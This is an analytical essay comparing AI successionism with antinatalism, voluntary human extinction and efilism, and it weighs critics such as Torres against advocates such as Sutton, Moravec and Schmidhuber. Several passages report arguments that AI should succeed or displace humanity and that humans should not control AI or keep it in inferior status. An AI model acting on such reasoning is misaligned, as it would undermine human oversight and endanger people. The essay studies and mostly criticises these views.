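# Is AI successionism morally akin to antinatalism and voluntary human extinction?

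## Antinatalism, voluntary extinction and AI successionism

AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should, or may rightly, take over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans die out. Critics compare it with two older positions. Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) asks people to stop having children so that the biosphere can recover. All three are compatible with a world without humans. For that reason, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, groups VHEMT with those in Silicon Valley who want to replace humanity. Torres uses the term "pro-extinctionism" for views on which it would be better if our species no longer existed.

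An obvious objection to the comparison is that antinatalists think bringing a mind into the world harms it, while successionists want to create minds more capable than any so far. The dispute is therefore partly about which feature of the views should determine whether they are morally akin: the fate they accept for humanity, their reasons for accepting it, the means, or what comes afterwards.

The name "AI successionism" is contested. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel defined AI successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir", the next step in cosmic evolution. They think it wrong to hold AIs back, or even to align them with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. They would hand over the world to AIs and accept our own extinction. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*,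 quotes this definition and worries that the label hides a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley also expect posthumans (beings descended from or made by humans that are no longer human) to supersede our species, but they want to become those posthumans themselves, through enhancement or by uploading their minds. This route is merger, whereas successionism concerns separate machines that take our place.

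### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, gave antinatalism its best-known modern defence in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). His argument starts from a four-part comparison between existing and never existing.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys the absence |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because the absence deprives nobody |

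The left-hand column is common sense. All the work happens on the right, where the two absences get different marks.

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain, because the absence of pain is good and its presence is bad. He denies that existing has a real advantage when it comes to pleasure, even though pleasure is good and its absence is merely "not bad". Pleasure makes things better for somebody who would otherwise go without it, and a person who never exists does not go without anything. He compares a person who often falls ill but recovers fast with one who never falls ill and has no capacity for fast recovery. The capacity is good for the first person, but the second is no worse off for lacking it. Since never existing is better on pain and no worse on pleasure, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is a net harm to anyone whose life will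 contain any pain at all. He accepts that this includes a life of bliss marred by a single pinprick.

That argument makes having a child harmful but not necessarily wrong, since nobody would condemn parents for a harm as slight as a pinprick. Benatar therefore adds that people's lives are much worse than they think, and that they misjudge them because they remember selectively and adapt to misfortune. He concludes that people should not have children, because doing so imposes a serious harm on someone who cannot consent to it.

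The step to extinction is short. If procreation is wrong for every couple, then universal good behaviour would empty the planet in little more than a century. Benatar welcomes this. As Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reconstructs the reasoning, the comparison works for whole worlds as it does for single lives. A world with people in it is part good and part bad, an empty one is good and not bad, so the empty world is better and apparently good in its own right. (Simon Knutsson, another philosopher in this camp, stops a step earlier. Knutsson calls an empty world the best possible one but would not call it good.)

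None of this implies that living people should die. Benatar distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing, because someone who already exists usually has an interest in continuing to live, which someone who never exists lacks. He also worries that the last generation's lives might be so wretched that creating some new people could be justified, despite his rule against it. He calls this "phased extinction".

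The standard objection is that Benatar judges absent pain and absent pleasure by different rules, and that the asymmetry disappears if he applies the same rule to both. If an absent pleasure is not bad because nobody is there to miss it, then an absent pain is not good either, because nobody is there to feel relief. If we instead consider the interests of the person who might have existed, the absent pain is good, but the absent pleasure is bad.

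Benatar replies that either way of sticking to one rule conflicts with judgments nearly everyone shares. Most people believe we have a duty not to create a child who would live in agony, but no duty to create a happy one. We feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. The asymmetry explains these judgments. Critics say a more modest principle would also explain them, such as that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to benefit. Benatar answers that even people who believe in strong duties to benefit others rarely include a duty to have happy children. That is a fair point about duties, but it shows only that the asymmetry fits certain intuitions. The asymmetry also implies that no ordinary life was worth starting, and a reader may well be more confident that this is false than that those intuitions are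 right.

### The misanthropic argument

In 2015 Benatar published a second argument, which he calls misanthropic, based on the harm people do rather than the harm they suffer. He argues that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death and will probably continue to do so. Humans are such a species, he argues, as their treatment of one another and of other animals shows, so we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans. Because the duty is presumptive, it allows exceptions. The argument does not depend on the asymmetry, and someone who thinks most human lives are a pleasure to live could still accept it.

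*Philosophical Misanthropy*, in Philosophy Now, distinguishes the everyday misanthrope, who like Molière's Alceste detests people and wants to get away from them, from someone who condemns humanity on moral grounds. Benatar's argument is misanthropic in the second sense, so the label is not an admission of hatred.

Benatar's two arguments have different implications for creating beings who are not human. He thinks coming into existence harms every sentient being, so his asymmetry argument would apply to a machine that could suffer. His misanthropic argument gives no reason against building a machine that did no harm.

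### VHEMT and the biosphere

VHEMT gives the same advice for the sake of other species. In *These EXIT Times* (1991), the movement's first newsletter, editor Les U. Knight presented the voluntary extinction of *Homo sapiens* as the hopeful alternative to the extinction of millions of species of plants and animals. Thirty years later, VHEMT still argued on its home page that the biosphere can return to good health if humans phase themselves out by ceasing to breed.

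Knight's case for voluntary extinction doesn't depend on life being bad for the person who lives it. Knight expected the remaining people to live better as their numbers fell, and their lives to become more valuable as they became rarer. Knight wrote that volunteers love babies as much as anyone, and that the problem is that babies become adults. A couple who already have six children can join if they decide to have no more.

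VHEMT's motto is "May we live long and die out". Knight explained that "may" expresses a wish, not a command. "We" means everybody, so there is no enemy group, and "live" is what people have a right to do until they die. A disclaimer in the same issue dissociates the newsletter from anyone who advocates involuntary human extinction. Knight also rejected war and epidemics as means of extinction, partly because populations recover from them and partly because killing people is immoral. The newsletter put the chances of everyone volunteering at "slim and none" but held that the choice was still the right one. On this evidence, VHEMT is closer to a personal ethic with a very distant hope of extinction than to a plan for it.

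On the front page, Knight denied that volunteers are "just a bunch of misanthropes and anti-social, Malthusian misfits" who enjoy human disasters. A chart inside sorts attitudes to the ecological crisis into seven phases. Misanthropy belongs to the fourth, "hopeless anger", in which people may first consider human extinction but do so without love. Volunteers are supposed to have moved beyond this phase. This is convincing as a denial of hatred but weaker as a denial of misanthropy in the philosophical sense, because in the final phase the volunteer accepts that humans are "hopeless as a species".

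### Dying out and killing off

Benatar contrasts a "dying-extinction", in which people live out their lives and leave no children, with a "killing-extinction", which cuts lives short against people's will. He accepts only the first, and Knight's disclaimer commits VHEMT to the same position.

Efilists reject that limit. Efilism (from "life" spelled backwards) combines antinatalism with pro-mortalism, the belief that suicide and, on one reading, murder can be justified because death spares people later suffering. Torres's Truthdig essay traces it to negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only obligation is to minimise suffering. On that theory, a world without sentient life is the best world, and the wishes of those who would rather stay alive do not matter in themselves. Efilists accept this conclusion and would press a "big red button" that erased the world. In May 2025 Guy Edward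 Bartkus, whom Torres identifies as an efilist, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI attributed the attack to "antinatalist beliefs", which is accurate but could wrongly suggest that Benatar's antinatalism permits such violence. Torres estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists.

The ecological case also has a violent fringe. Torres cites the Gaia Liberation Front, which regards humanity as a cancer on the biosphere and urges a few radicals to exterminate it. Both the ecological case and the case from suffering have attracted people who would wait for humanity to die out and people who would kill it. We therefore can't infer what someone would do to end humanity from their reasons for wanting it gone, and this applies to successionists too.

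### Metzinger's benevolent machine

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger linked artificial intelligence to antinatalism in a thought experiment some years before "successionism" became a talking point. *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017) imagines a superintelligence that knows far more than we do and that we recognise as an authority on ethics too. It is benevolent and respects the values we gave it, so the usual fear of a machine with the wrong goals does not arise.

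The machine studies us and finds that conscious creatures on Earth suffer, and fail to get what they want, much more often than they notice. Over a lifetime, almost none of them experience as much happiness as suffering. It also finds that suffering differs in kind from happiness, because suffering brings an urgent demand for change and a sense of losing control. Most of us already partly believe this, since we think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to cheer up someone who is content. The machine infers from this that we value reducing suffering more than increasing joy, though we had not realised it. Since no one can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

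Metzinger argues that we can't see this for ourselves because we have an "existence bias". We evolved to prolong our lives by almost any means, whether or not doing so is good for us. The machine has no such bias. Metzinger predicts that humans would go to war with it at once, however good its arguments.

Metzinger's argument resembles Benatar's but is easier to refute, because it depends on how much creatures suffer, whereas Benatar's asymmetry counts against creating even an excellent life with a little pain in it. Metzinger grants that his factual premise might be false, or that we could make it false for ourselves through meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology, perhaps with the machine's help, though wild animals would go on suffering. His argument also treats our wish to go on living as a bias. But he denies that there are moral facts for the machine to discover. Its task is only to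 make our existing values consistent, and the wish to go on living is among the strongest of them. He needs a further argument for dismissing that wish as a distortion while keeping the dislike of pain as a guide.

Metzinger uses the scenario to think about what a machine that shared our values might conclude from them, says it is "not a prediction", and attaches no probability to it. The machine acts for our sake and does not seek to take our place, so it is not a successor in the sense that concerns successionists. Metzinger remarks that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reason to. Metzinger has also long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because conscious machines might add enormously to the world's suffering. Metzinger therefore wants to prevent the universe full of digital minds that some successionists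 look forward to.

### Two distinctions about extinction

Arguments about all these views go wrong when people use "extinction" for different things. Torres (2025) begins *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* by distinguishing going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state that follows. Two people may agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped us out, one because of the eight billion deaths and the other mainly because of all the people who would never be born.

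Torres sorts the main positions by their view of the second stage, being extinct. On "equivalence views", which Torres broadly shares, extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad, so there would be nothing to regret if everyone freely chose not to have children. On "further-loss views", being extinct is also bad, perhaps far worse than any way of going extinct. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with individuals being celibate but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though nearly all of them think bringing it about violently would be terrible. To test these views, Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by honest argument, that Benatar is right, after which humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence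 theorist would see nothing wrong with this outcome, Sidgwick would condemn it, and Benatar would presumably welcome it.

The other distinction is whether humanity leaves successors. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, with or without successors, while final extinction also requires that it leave none. In a Truthdig essay, Torres classes efilists and VHEMT as favoring final extinction, reasoning in VHEMT's case that intelligent successors might keep wrecking the natural world. Benatar's view also favors final extinction if the successors could suffer. Successionists can accept terminal extinction, but they would see final extinction as a disaster because it leaves no successors.

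Ordinary speech and much of philosophy are unclear about what counts as human extinction. In *‘Humanity’: Constitution, Value and Extinction*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what "humanity" means when they discuss its end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres points out that, on that definition, a superintelligence could kill every member of our species and replace us without causing human extinction.

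## The case that successionism is a form of pro-extinctionism

A month after the Palm Springs bombing, Torres argued in Truthdig that efilists are the least of our worries, because a far more powerful group of pro-extinctionists works in Silicon Valley. The argument has five steps:

1. A view is pro-extinctionist if it implies that the world would be better without *Homo sapiens*.
2. Efilists and VHEMT want final extinction, with no successors.
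3. Successionists want terminal extinction without final extinction, because they want AIs or other posthumans to carry on.
4. Final extinction includes terminal extinction, so both groups want a future with no *Homo sapiens* in it.
5. Both groups are therefore pro-extinctionist.

Torres calls this shared result the "common denominator". The two groups then disagree only about whether a new civilisation should follow us.

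The argument works for people who openly want humans gone, such as the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has argued that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for happier artificial creatures. But it groups views by a single feature of the outcome, the absence of humans. If two people want a factory demolished, one to restore a meadow and the other to build a hospital, we learn little about either by calling them both anti-factory.

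The grouping does reveal one real similarity, though the similarity cuts across Torres's division. Efilists want an empty world because it would end suffering. VHEMT wants humans to make room for other species. A successionist like Shiller also wants humans to make room, but for machines rather than other species, and so reasons more like VHEMT than efilists do.

The third premise is the weak one, because many successionists hold only that AI may rightly take over *even if* humans die out, which is different from wanting humans to die out. Torres has a second argument that applies to these successionists.

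### Would posthumans keep us around?

Torres uses "extinction neutralism" for indifference to whether humans survive once posthumans exist. One example is Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to move beyond human limits), who suggests that "legacy humans" might live on into the posthuman era. Torres imagines these humans in pens, like gorillas in a zoo, or as pets. Another is the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve becoming "something beyond the humanity of today" but never adds that our species should then die out.

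In an October 2026 newsletter, Torres distinguishes between creating or becoming posthumans and then replacing humanity with them. People who accept the first step but reject the second hold what Torres calls a "coexistence view". Torres thinks coexistence would lead to replacement because posthumans would run science, the economy and politics, and so would have no use for humans. Humans would also keep using resources that posthumans believed they could put to better use. Posthumans would therefore have both a reason to get rid of us and the power to do it. Torres concludes that extinction neutralism is in practice almost the same as pro-extinctionism.

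This inference depends on what posthumans would value. Posthumans who wanted to get the most value out of every resource would have a reason to remove us, but those who cared about existing people, or kept promises to them, would have a reason not to. Torres assumes that posthumans would have the maximising ethics that Torres criticises in their makers. That is a fair worry, since makers may pass on their values, but it doesn't apply to every possible posthuman.

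The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so posthumans who could capture the rest would also lose almost nothing by leaving us the planet. This helps only if they care about us at least a little. A strict maximiser would take the Earth's share too, and would probably start there, because we would have built it on Earth.

Torres compares humans under posthuman rule to the white rhino, whose survival makes no difference to our economy or politics. The rhino's history supports both sides. Poachers had reduced the northern subspecies to two females by 2018. Conservationists brought the southern subspecies back from fewer than a hundred animals to many thousands, although it was no more useful to the economy than the northern one.

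In *The penalty of Adams*, Milan Ćirković (2026) argues from biology that new forms of life need not end older ones. Microbes that breathe oxygen did not wipe out those that can't, complex cells gave bacteria new places to live, and birds flourished alongside mammals. Even if AI is the next step in evolution, he argues, it is a fallacy to infer that it will exterminate us. He is right that nothing in evolution makes replacement necessary. But Torres compares separate AIs to an invasive species released on an island, and such species often cause extinctions. Many of the microbes that can't tolerate oxygen survive today in places like mud and animal guts. Humans could survive in a similar way and still lose most of what they value about their present position.

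Coexistence could well fail, but Torres has not shown that it almost certainly would. Even if Torres were right, Ord would be mistaken about the consequences of his hopes, but he would not be hoping for extinction. If engineers can show that a dam will burst, they should stop it, but an official who approved it in the belief that the village below was safe did not favour drowning the village.

### What Torres believes

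A Guardian profile called Torres a pro-extinctionist, a label Torres rejects. In the 2025 article on superintelligence and extinction, Torres wrote "I am not a pro-extinctionist", but admitted some sympathy with three arguments for the view: that existence is inherently bad, that the world happens to be full of suffering, and that humans are destroying the biosphere. Torres is "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist", and so judges extinction by the harm involved in going extinct. The qualifications include some sympathy for further-loss views, including one Torres calls "humanism".

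This position weakens the argument from the common denominator. If being extinct is not bad in itself, the absence of *Homo sapiens* can't be what makes either VHEMT or successionism wrong. An equivalence theorist would have no objection if everyone freely chose to have no children and left the planet to the machines. An equivalence theorist's best objection is that successionists might end humanity by force or against people's wishes, which VHEMT rules out. Torres's Truthdig essay ends by appealing to readers who value our species and want it to flourish, which fits the humanism better than the equivalence view.

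### Merger and replacement

Torres dislikes the term "AI successionism" because it leaves out people who want humans to merge with AI. Torres expects those people to argue publicly with successionists about which kind of pro-extinctionism is best.

Torres names several people in the merger camp. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that we will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too early. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that uploaded minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he adds that they carry risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI will kill everyone, once wondered whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

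Yudkowsky's remark is better evidence than Amodei's, because Yudkowsky at least raises the question of whether biological humans should continue. Amodei describes a possibility, and Torres concedes that he would probably never say in public that our species should die out. To infer pro-extinctionism from Amodei's remark, Torres again needs the argument that coexistence would collapse.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of merging with AI, answers the charge of replacement by saying that we would become the posthumans ourselves. On this view, *Homo sapiens* could end without anyone having to die, just as childhood ends when a person grows up.

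For merger by uploading, the reply works only if the upload is the same person as the original human. Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that it is not, and cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. In Torres's main argument, there are two copies of your uploaded mind, one in France and one in China. If both are you, then you are in two places at once, and if one dies, you are both dead and alive. Torres thinks this makes no sense, and concludes that uploading your mind would not upload *you*, because a self, unlike a mind, cannot be duplicated.

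The argument shows that two separate copies can't both be you, but not that a single upload, which nobody ever copied, would fail to be you. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from puzzles like this that identity is not what matters in survival. He thought that if your memories, character and plans continue in the right way, you have what matters even if the result is not strictly you. A defender of merger could also propose replacing the brain a few cells at a time, so that there is no moment when one person stops and another starts. Neither reply helps if the machine isn't conscious, because nobody would be there to survive.

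Kurzweil's reply doesn't defeat Torres's classification, since a world where everyone had uploaded would contain no *Homo sapiens*, but it does affect the moral verdict. If people survive uploading, everyone could choose it and the species would end without any deaths. Torres, as an equivalence theorist, would then have little to object to. If Pigliucci is right that people don't survive it, uploading would kill everyone who chose it expecting to live, and the merger would really be their replacement by machines with their memories.

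Some advocates of transformation don't want to upload their minds. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. Thiel wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but said of uploading, "I'd rather have my body."

### Objections to the grouping

Torres's criticism extends beyond successionism to a bundle of ideologies that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements aim to enhance humans, settle space, prepare for superhuman AI, reason better, do good efficiently and give weight to the distant future. Torres holds that nearly everyone in these movements falls somewhere between extinction neutralism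 and outright pro-extinctionism.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the term refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, yet both assume that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. But Brennan argues that Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone taking part, since an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

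Murilo Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, calls this the fallacy of composition. He also has a personal grievance, because Torres had linked a paper he wrote with Andrea Lavazza to "digital eugenics". In that paper, they argued that if human extinction were already imminent and irreversible, making silicon successors who preserved some of what is valuable in us would be better than doing nothing. A person can believe that and still regard extinction as a catastrophe. Wanting successors therefore doesn't imply wanting extinction, and Torres needs evidence that someone wants extinction before calling them a pro-extinctionist. Shiller supplies that evidence about himself, so neither objection helps him.

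The critic Adam Kirsch made a similar grouping in his book *The Revolt Against Humanity*. According to Ian James Kidd, in *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, the book pairs "Anthropocene antihumanists", who welcome our self-destruction as deserved punishment for what we have done to nature, with transhumanists, who look forward to engineered successors. The antihumanists blame science and ambition for our doom, while the transhumanists expect them to save us, but Kirsch finds "visions of a humanless world" in both. Kirsch groups people by their attitude to the end of human primacy, whereas Torres groups them by whether *Homo sapiens* survives. Torres's test is more exact but explains less about people's motives.

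In a review of Kirsch's book and one by the science journalist Adam Becker, Ćirković accuses Kirsch of a false symmetry. He says that a transhumanist future could still contain beings like us, or at least our values. Dying out without successors also prevents all further choices, while the transhumanist path leaves them open. This last difference is important, and Torres already recognizes it by distinguishing final from terminal extinction. Ćirković adds that most living transhumanists do not think the extinction of ordinary humans is necessary or desirable. If he is right, Kirsch is wrong about most transhumanists, but Torres's argument best fits the minority who do think it desirable.

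A different objection is that succession wouldn't be human extinction at all. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". If AIs count as descendants and have that status, humanity would survive its own replacement, and successionists would not be pro-extinctionists. Torres accepts that classifying them as pro-extinctionists depends on a narrow definition that covers only our species. But Torres suggests that if a superintelligence with our moral status killed all eight billion of us, we would have to call it something more like genocide. Neither successionists nor Torres can settle the moral question by choosing a definition of "human".

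### The charge of misanthropy

Critics also call successionists misanthropic. Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, distinguishes four attitudes the word can describe: disliking people in general, hating them in the sense of wishing them ill, despising them as inferior to oneself, and judging that humanity is morally bad. The last is a belief, so we can ask whether it is true, and people who hold it can apply it to themselves. Svoboda defends it and thinks the world would be better if humanity disappeared.

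Successionism requires none of these attitudes. A successionist may think that humans are good and that AIs will be better still. Ranking AIs above humans is closest to contempt, but a contemptuous person looks down on others, while a successionist belongs to the lower-ranked group. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, accuses tech leaders of a different attitude, indifference. Indifferent people don't wish anyone harm, but they may do little to prevent it.

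The charge grew louder in October 2026, when Elon Musk wrote on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then hands over control. Musk had earlier used the image to express a worry, and Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his August 2014 tweet hoping that we are "not just the biological boot loader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast this warning while still stressing the risks of AI.

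*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off the mask and thrown it on a bonfire. Dean Ball of OpenAI noted that Musk had also suggested that AI models might matter morally, and asked two other users whether they agreed with him. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) contrasts Musk's objection to cruelty towards AI with the harm Novak thinks Musk did to Americans by cutting the federal government.

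Musk's sentence gives humanity a purely instrumental role, which is reason enough for alarm, but it does not say that humans should disappear. In an interview two weeks later, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that humans could not expect to control a far superior intelligence, and that it would treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. He wants to build curiosity into AI so that it finds human civilisation worth studying. This is a view about coexistence and is poor evidence of hatred for humanity. The coexistence would be precarious, however, since human curiosity about chimpanzees has also put many of them in laboratories.

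Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of the industry, told Vox that he meets many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people" and that a future of AI would be better. He said some of them do not want a "bio baby" because it would attach them to the biological world, and they consider having human babies "fundamentally unethical". If the report is accurate, these people have reached the antinatalist conclusion about humans for a reason Benatar would reject, since he wants to spare the child and they want to keep the parents loyal to AI. But Lanier names nobody and gives no numbers, so his report is evidence that the view exists, not that it is common.

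In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) suggests why such views might spread. People who build AI tend to know the argument that it could end in catastrophe, and they also want to see themselves as good. Kulveit adds the sadness of becoming obsolete, the dread of extinction, the fear of ending up on the wrong side of history, and the habit of equating technology with progress. Together these produce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A story in which AI's replacement of humanity is noble or inevitable relieves that discomfort and lets the builders see themselves as heroes.

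Kulveit thinks people assemble this story from ideas already in circulation. Some devalue humanity, such as the ideas that we are just apes, that we are cruel and irrational, and that it would be only fair for something better to replace us after what we have done to animals and the environment. This last idea overlaps with VHEMT's case against humans. Others raise the standing of AIs, such as the ideas that they are our children and that preferring humans is a prejudice like racism. On this account, misanthropy helps make successionism attractive, but a successionist need not be misanthropic.

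Kulveit calls successionism "false and dangerous", but his main argument sets aside whether it is true and explains why it spreads. That explanation can't support his verdict, because a belief may comfort people and still be true. A critic could explain the opposite belief in a similar way, since most of us would find it comforting to learn that the universe needs humans. (Metzinger's machine would call this existence bias.) If Kulveit is right, the number of people in AI companies who hold the view is weaker evidence for it, because they would be drawn to it whether or not it was true. In an appendix, Kulveit argues against the view itself on the grounds that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that we understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk an irreversible replacement.

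## Why successionists reject the comparison

Kulveit explains why successionism attracts people, but successionists also give arguments for their view. These arguments are easier to judge if we separate four claims that people often conflate: that AI succession will happen, that it would be good, that humans should help bring it about, and that humans should disappear. Only the last is a wish for extinction, and a person can hold the other three without it.

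### Mind children and artilects

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism its central image, of robots as humanity's children, in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that we would build robots as intelligent as ourselves and benefit from their labour for a time. They would then seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about us. In *Robot* (1999) he advised that we should give these children every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

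This comes close to saying that humans should disappear, but Moravec pictured humanity as a retired parent rather than a pest. He also allowed that humans might merge with machines. *Mind Children* describes a robot surgeon that copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer layer by layer.

Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, forecast in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects". "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Terrans" would think the risk of extinction so great that they would be willing to kill to prevent it. He expected a war late this century with billions of deaths. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, though with misgivings, and he thought the Terrans' fear was reasonable. He therefore accepted the risk of human extinction for the sake of something he considered greater,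 knowing that many people would never agree to take that risk.

### Schmidhuber's uninterested machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, expects the most capable AIs to leave Earth because most of the solar system's matter and energy is elsewhere. He expects them to build robot factories in the asteroid belt and then spread through the galaxy over millions of years. In a 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session, he advised people to see humanity as a small stepping stone on the universe's path to greater complexity, and to be content with that.

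He gives several reasons for thinking that such AIs would have little interest in harming us. What they need is mostly elsewhere. Beings also pay most attention to those they can compete or cooperate with, which for an advanced AI would be other AIs. And curious AIs would want to study life, and the civilisation that made them, at least until they understood both. In 2017 he told the Guardian that they would pay as much attention to us as we do to ants. We have not exterminated the ants, he likes to point out, and he has said that all of them together weigh about as much as all of us. (That is too generous. In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated the ants' biomass at about a fifth of ours.)

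Schmidhuber's ant analogy is a good answer to the fear that AIs will hate us, but a poor one to the fear that they won't care about us. Few people want to kill ants in general, but road builders don't check for nests before they pour the asphalt. His argument works only if the AIs build somewhere else and leave us alone before they go.

### Sutton and the inevitable

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is probably the most eminent scientist to defend succession openly. He won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn by trial and reward. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

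1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion is broader than "AI takes over", because he counts "AI-enabled, augmented humans" among the possible successors. His argument implies that humans will either be replaced by AI or merge with it, but not which.

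The claim about disagreement supports his conclusion less than he thinks. People have restrained some technologies without agreeing on how to run the world. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Superintelligence would be harder to restrain than either technology, because it could make far more money than cloning and, unlike nuclear weapons, needs no uranium. Succession is therefore likely if researchers succeed, but not inevitable.

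Sutton predicts that AI will succeed humanity, but he also campaigns against centralized control, which is what would most likely prevent it. In *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA, Sutton (2026) urged people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek "decentralized cooperation" instead. We should therefore treat his prediction as partly a plan.

Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it. Everyone now alive will die, and this is no reason to be glad about it. If we knew succession could not be stopped, we would have reason to prepare for it and to stop trying to prevent it. We could still regret it and try to delay it, and a delay would matter a great deal to the people alive in the meantime. Sutton partly grants this. He told Patel that there could be good and bad outcomes, and that he was "just trying to be realistic" before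 asking how we should feel.

He has separate reasons for feeling good about succession. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would complete that project. Another is that succession would be a major transition for the universe. Dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but life is now giving rise to designed beings that can design others. He thinks we should be proud of our part in this.

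The science would be a real achievement, but people can admire it without wanting to be replaced. The sequence of stages is an even weaker reason to favor succession, because a stage isn't better just for coming later. For example, the universe will probably reach a stage in which all the stars have burnt out.

Sutton's comparison of AIs to offspring does more to explain his attitude. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our children or to be horrified because they are not us. He found this puzzling, since such a strong feeling hardly seems like a choice. If AIs are our offspring, being surpassed by them is no tragedy, because most parents hope their children will do better than they did. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human and we would not happily hand power to a generation of future Nazis. Sutton answered that most people already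 have little influence over who holds power. He added that he is open to change because he thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad". This is the closest he comes to misanthropy, and it is mild, since he granted that humanity might be the best thing so far.

The comparison also overlooks that children in ordinary families usually outlive their parents without displacing them. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, Sutton said that AIs might "displace us from existence", but still argued that we should not resist. He therefore accepts terminal extinction as a possible result, though he does not present it as the purpose.

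He argues against controlling AI by comparing the politics of AI to the politics of people. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he warned against keeping AIs in an inferior status and suggested they might eventually assert their place as our successors. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one's own way, because people with different visions would then fight over it. He also argued that we should avoid feeling entitled merely because we were here first.

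That is good advice for people, who are roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes thought that people have reason to make peace because even the weakest can kill the strongest. But Sutton expects the most intelligent beings to end up with the resources and the power, and then nothing would oblige them to cooperate with us. His forecast therefore undermines his case for decentralised cooperation, except perhaps among the AIs themselves.

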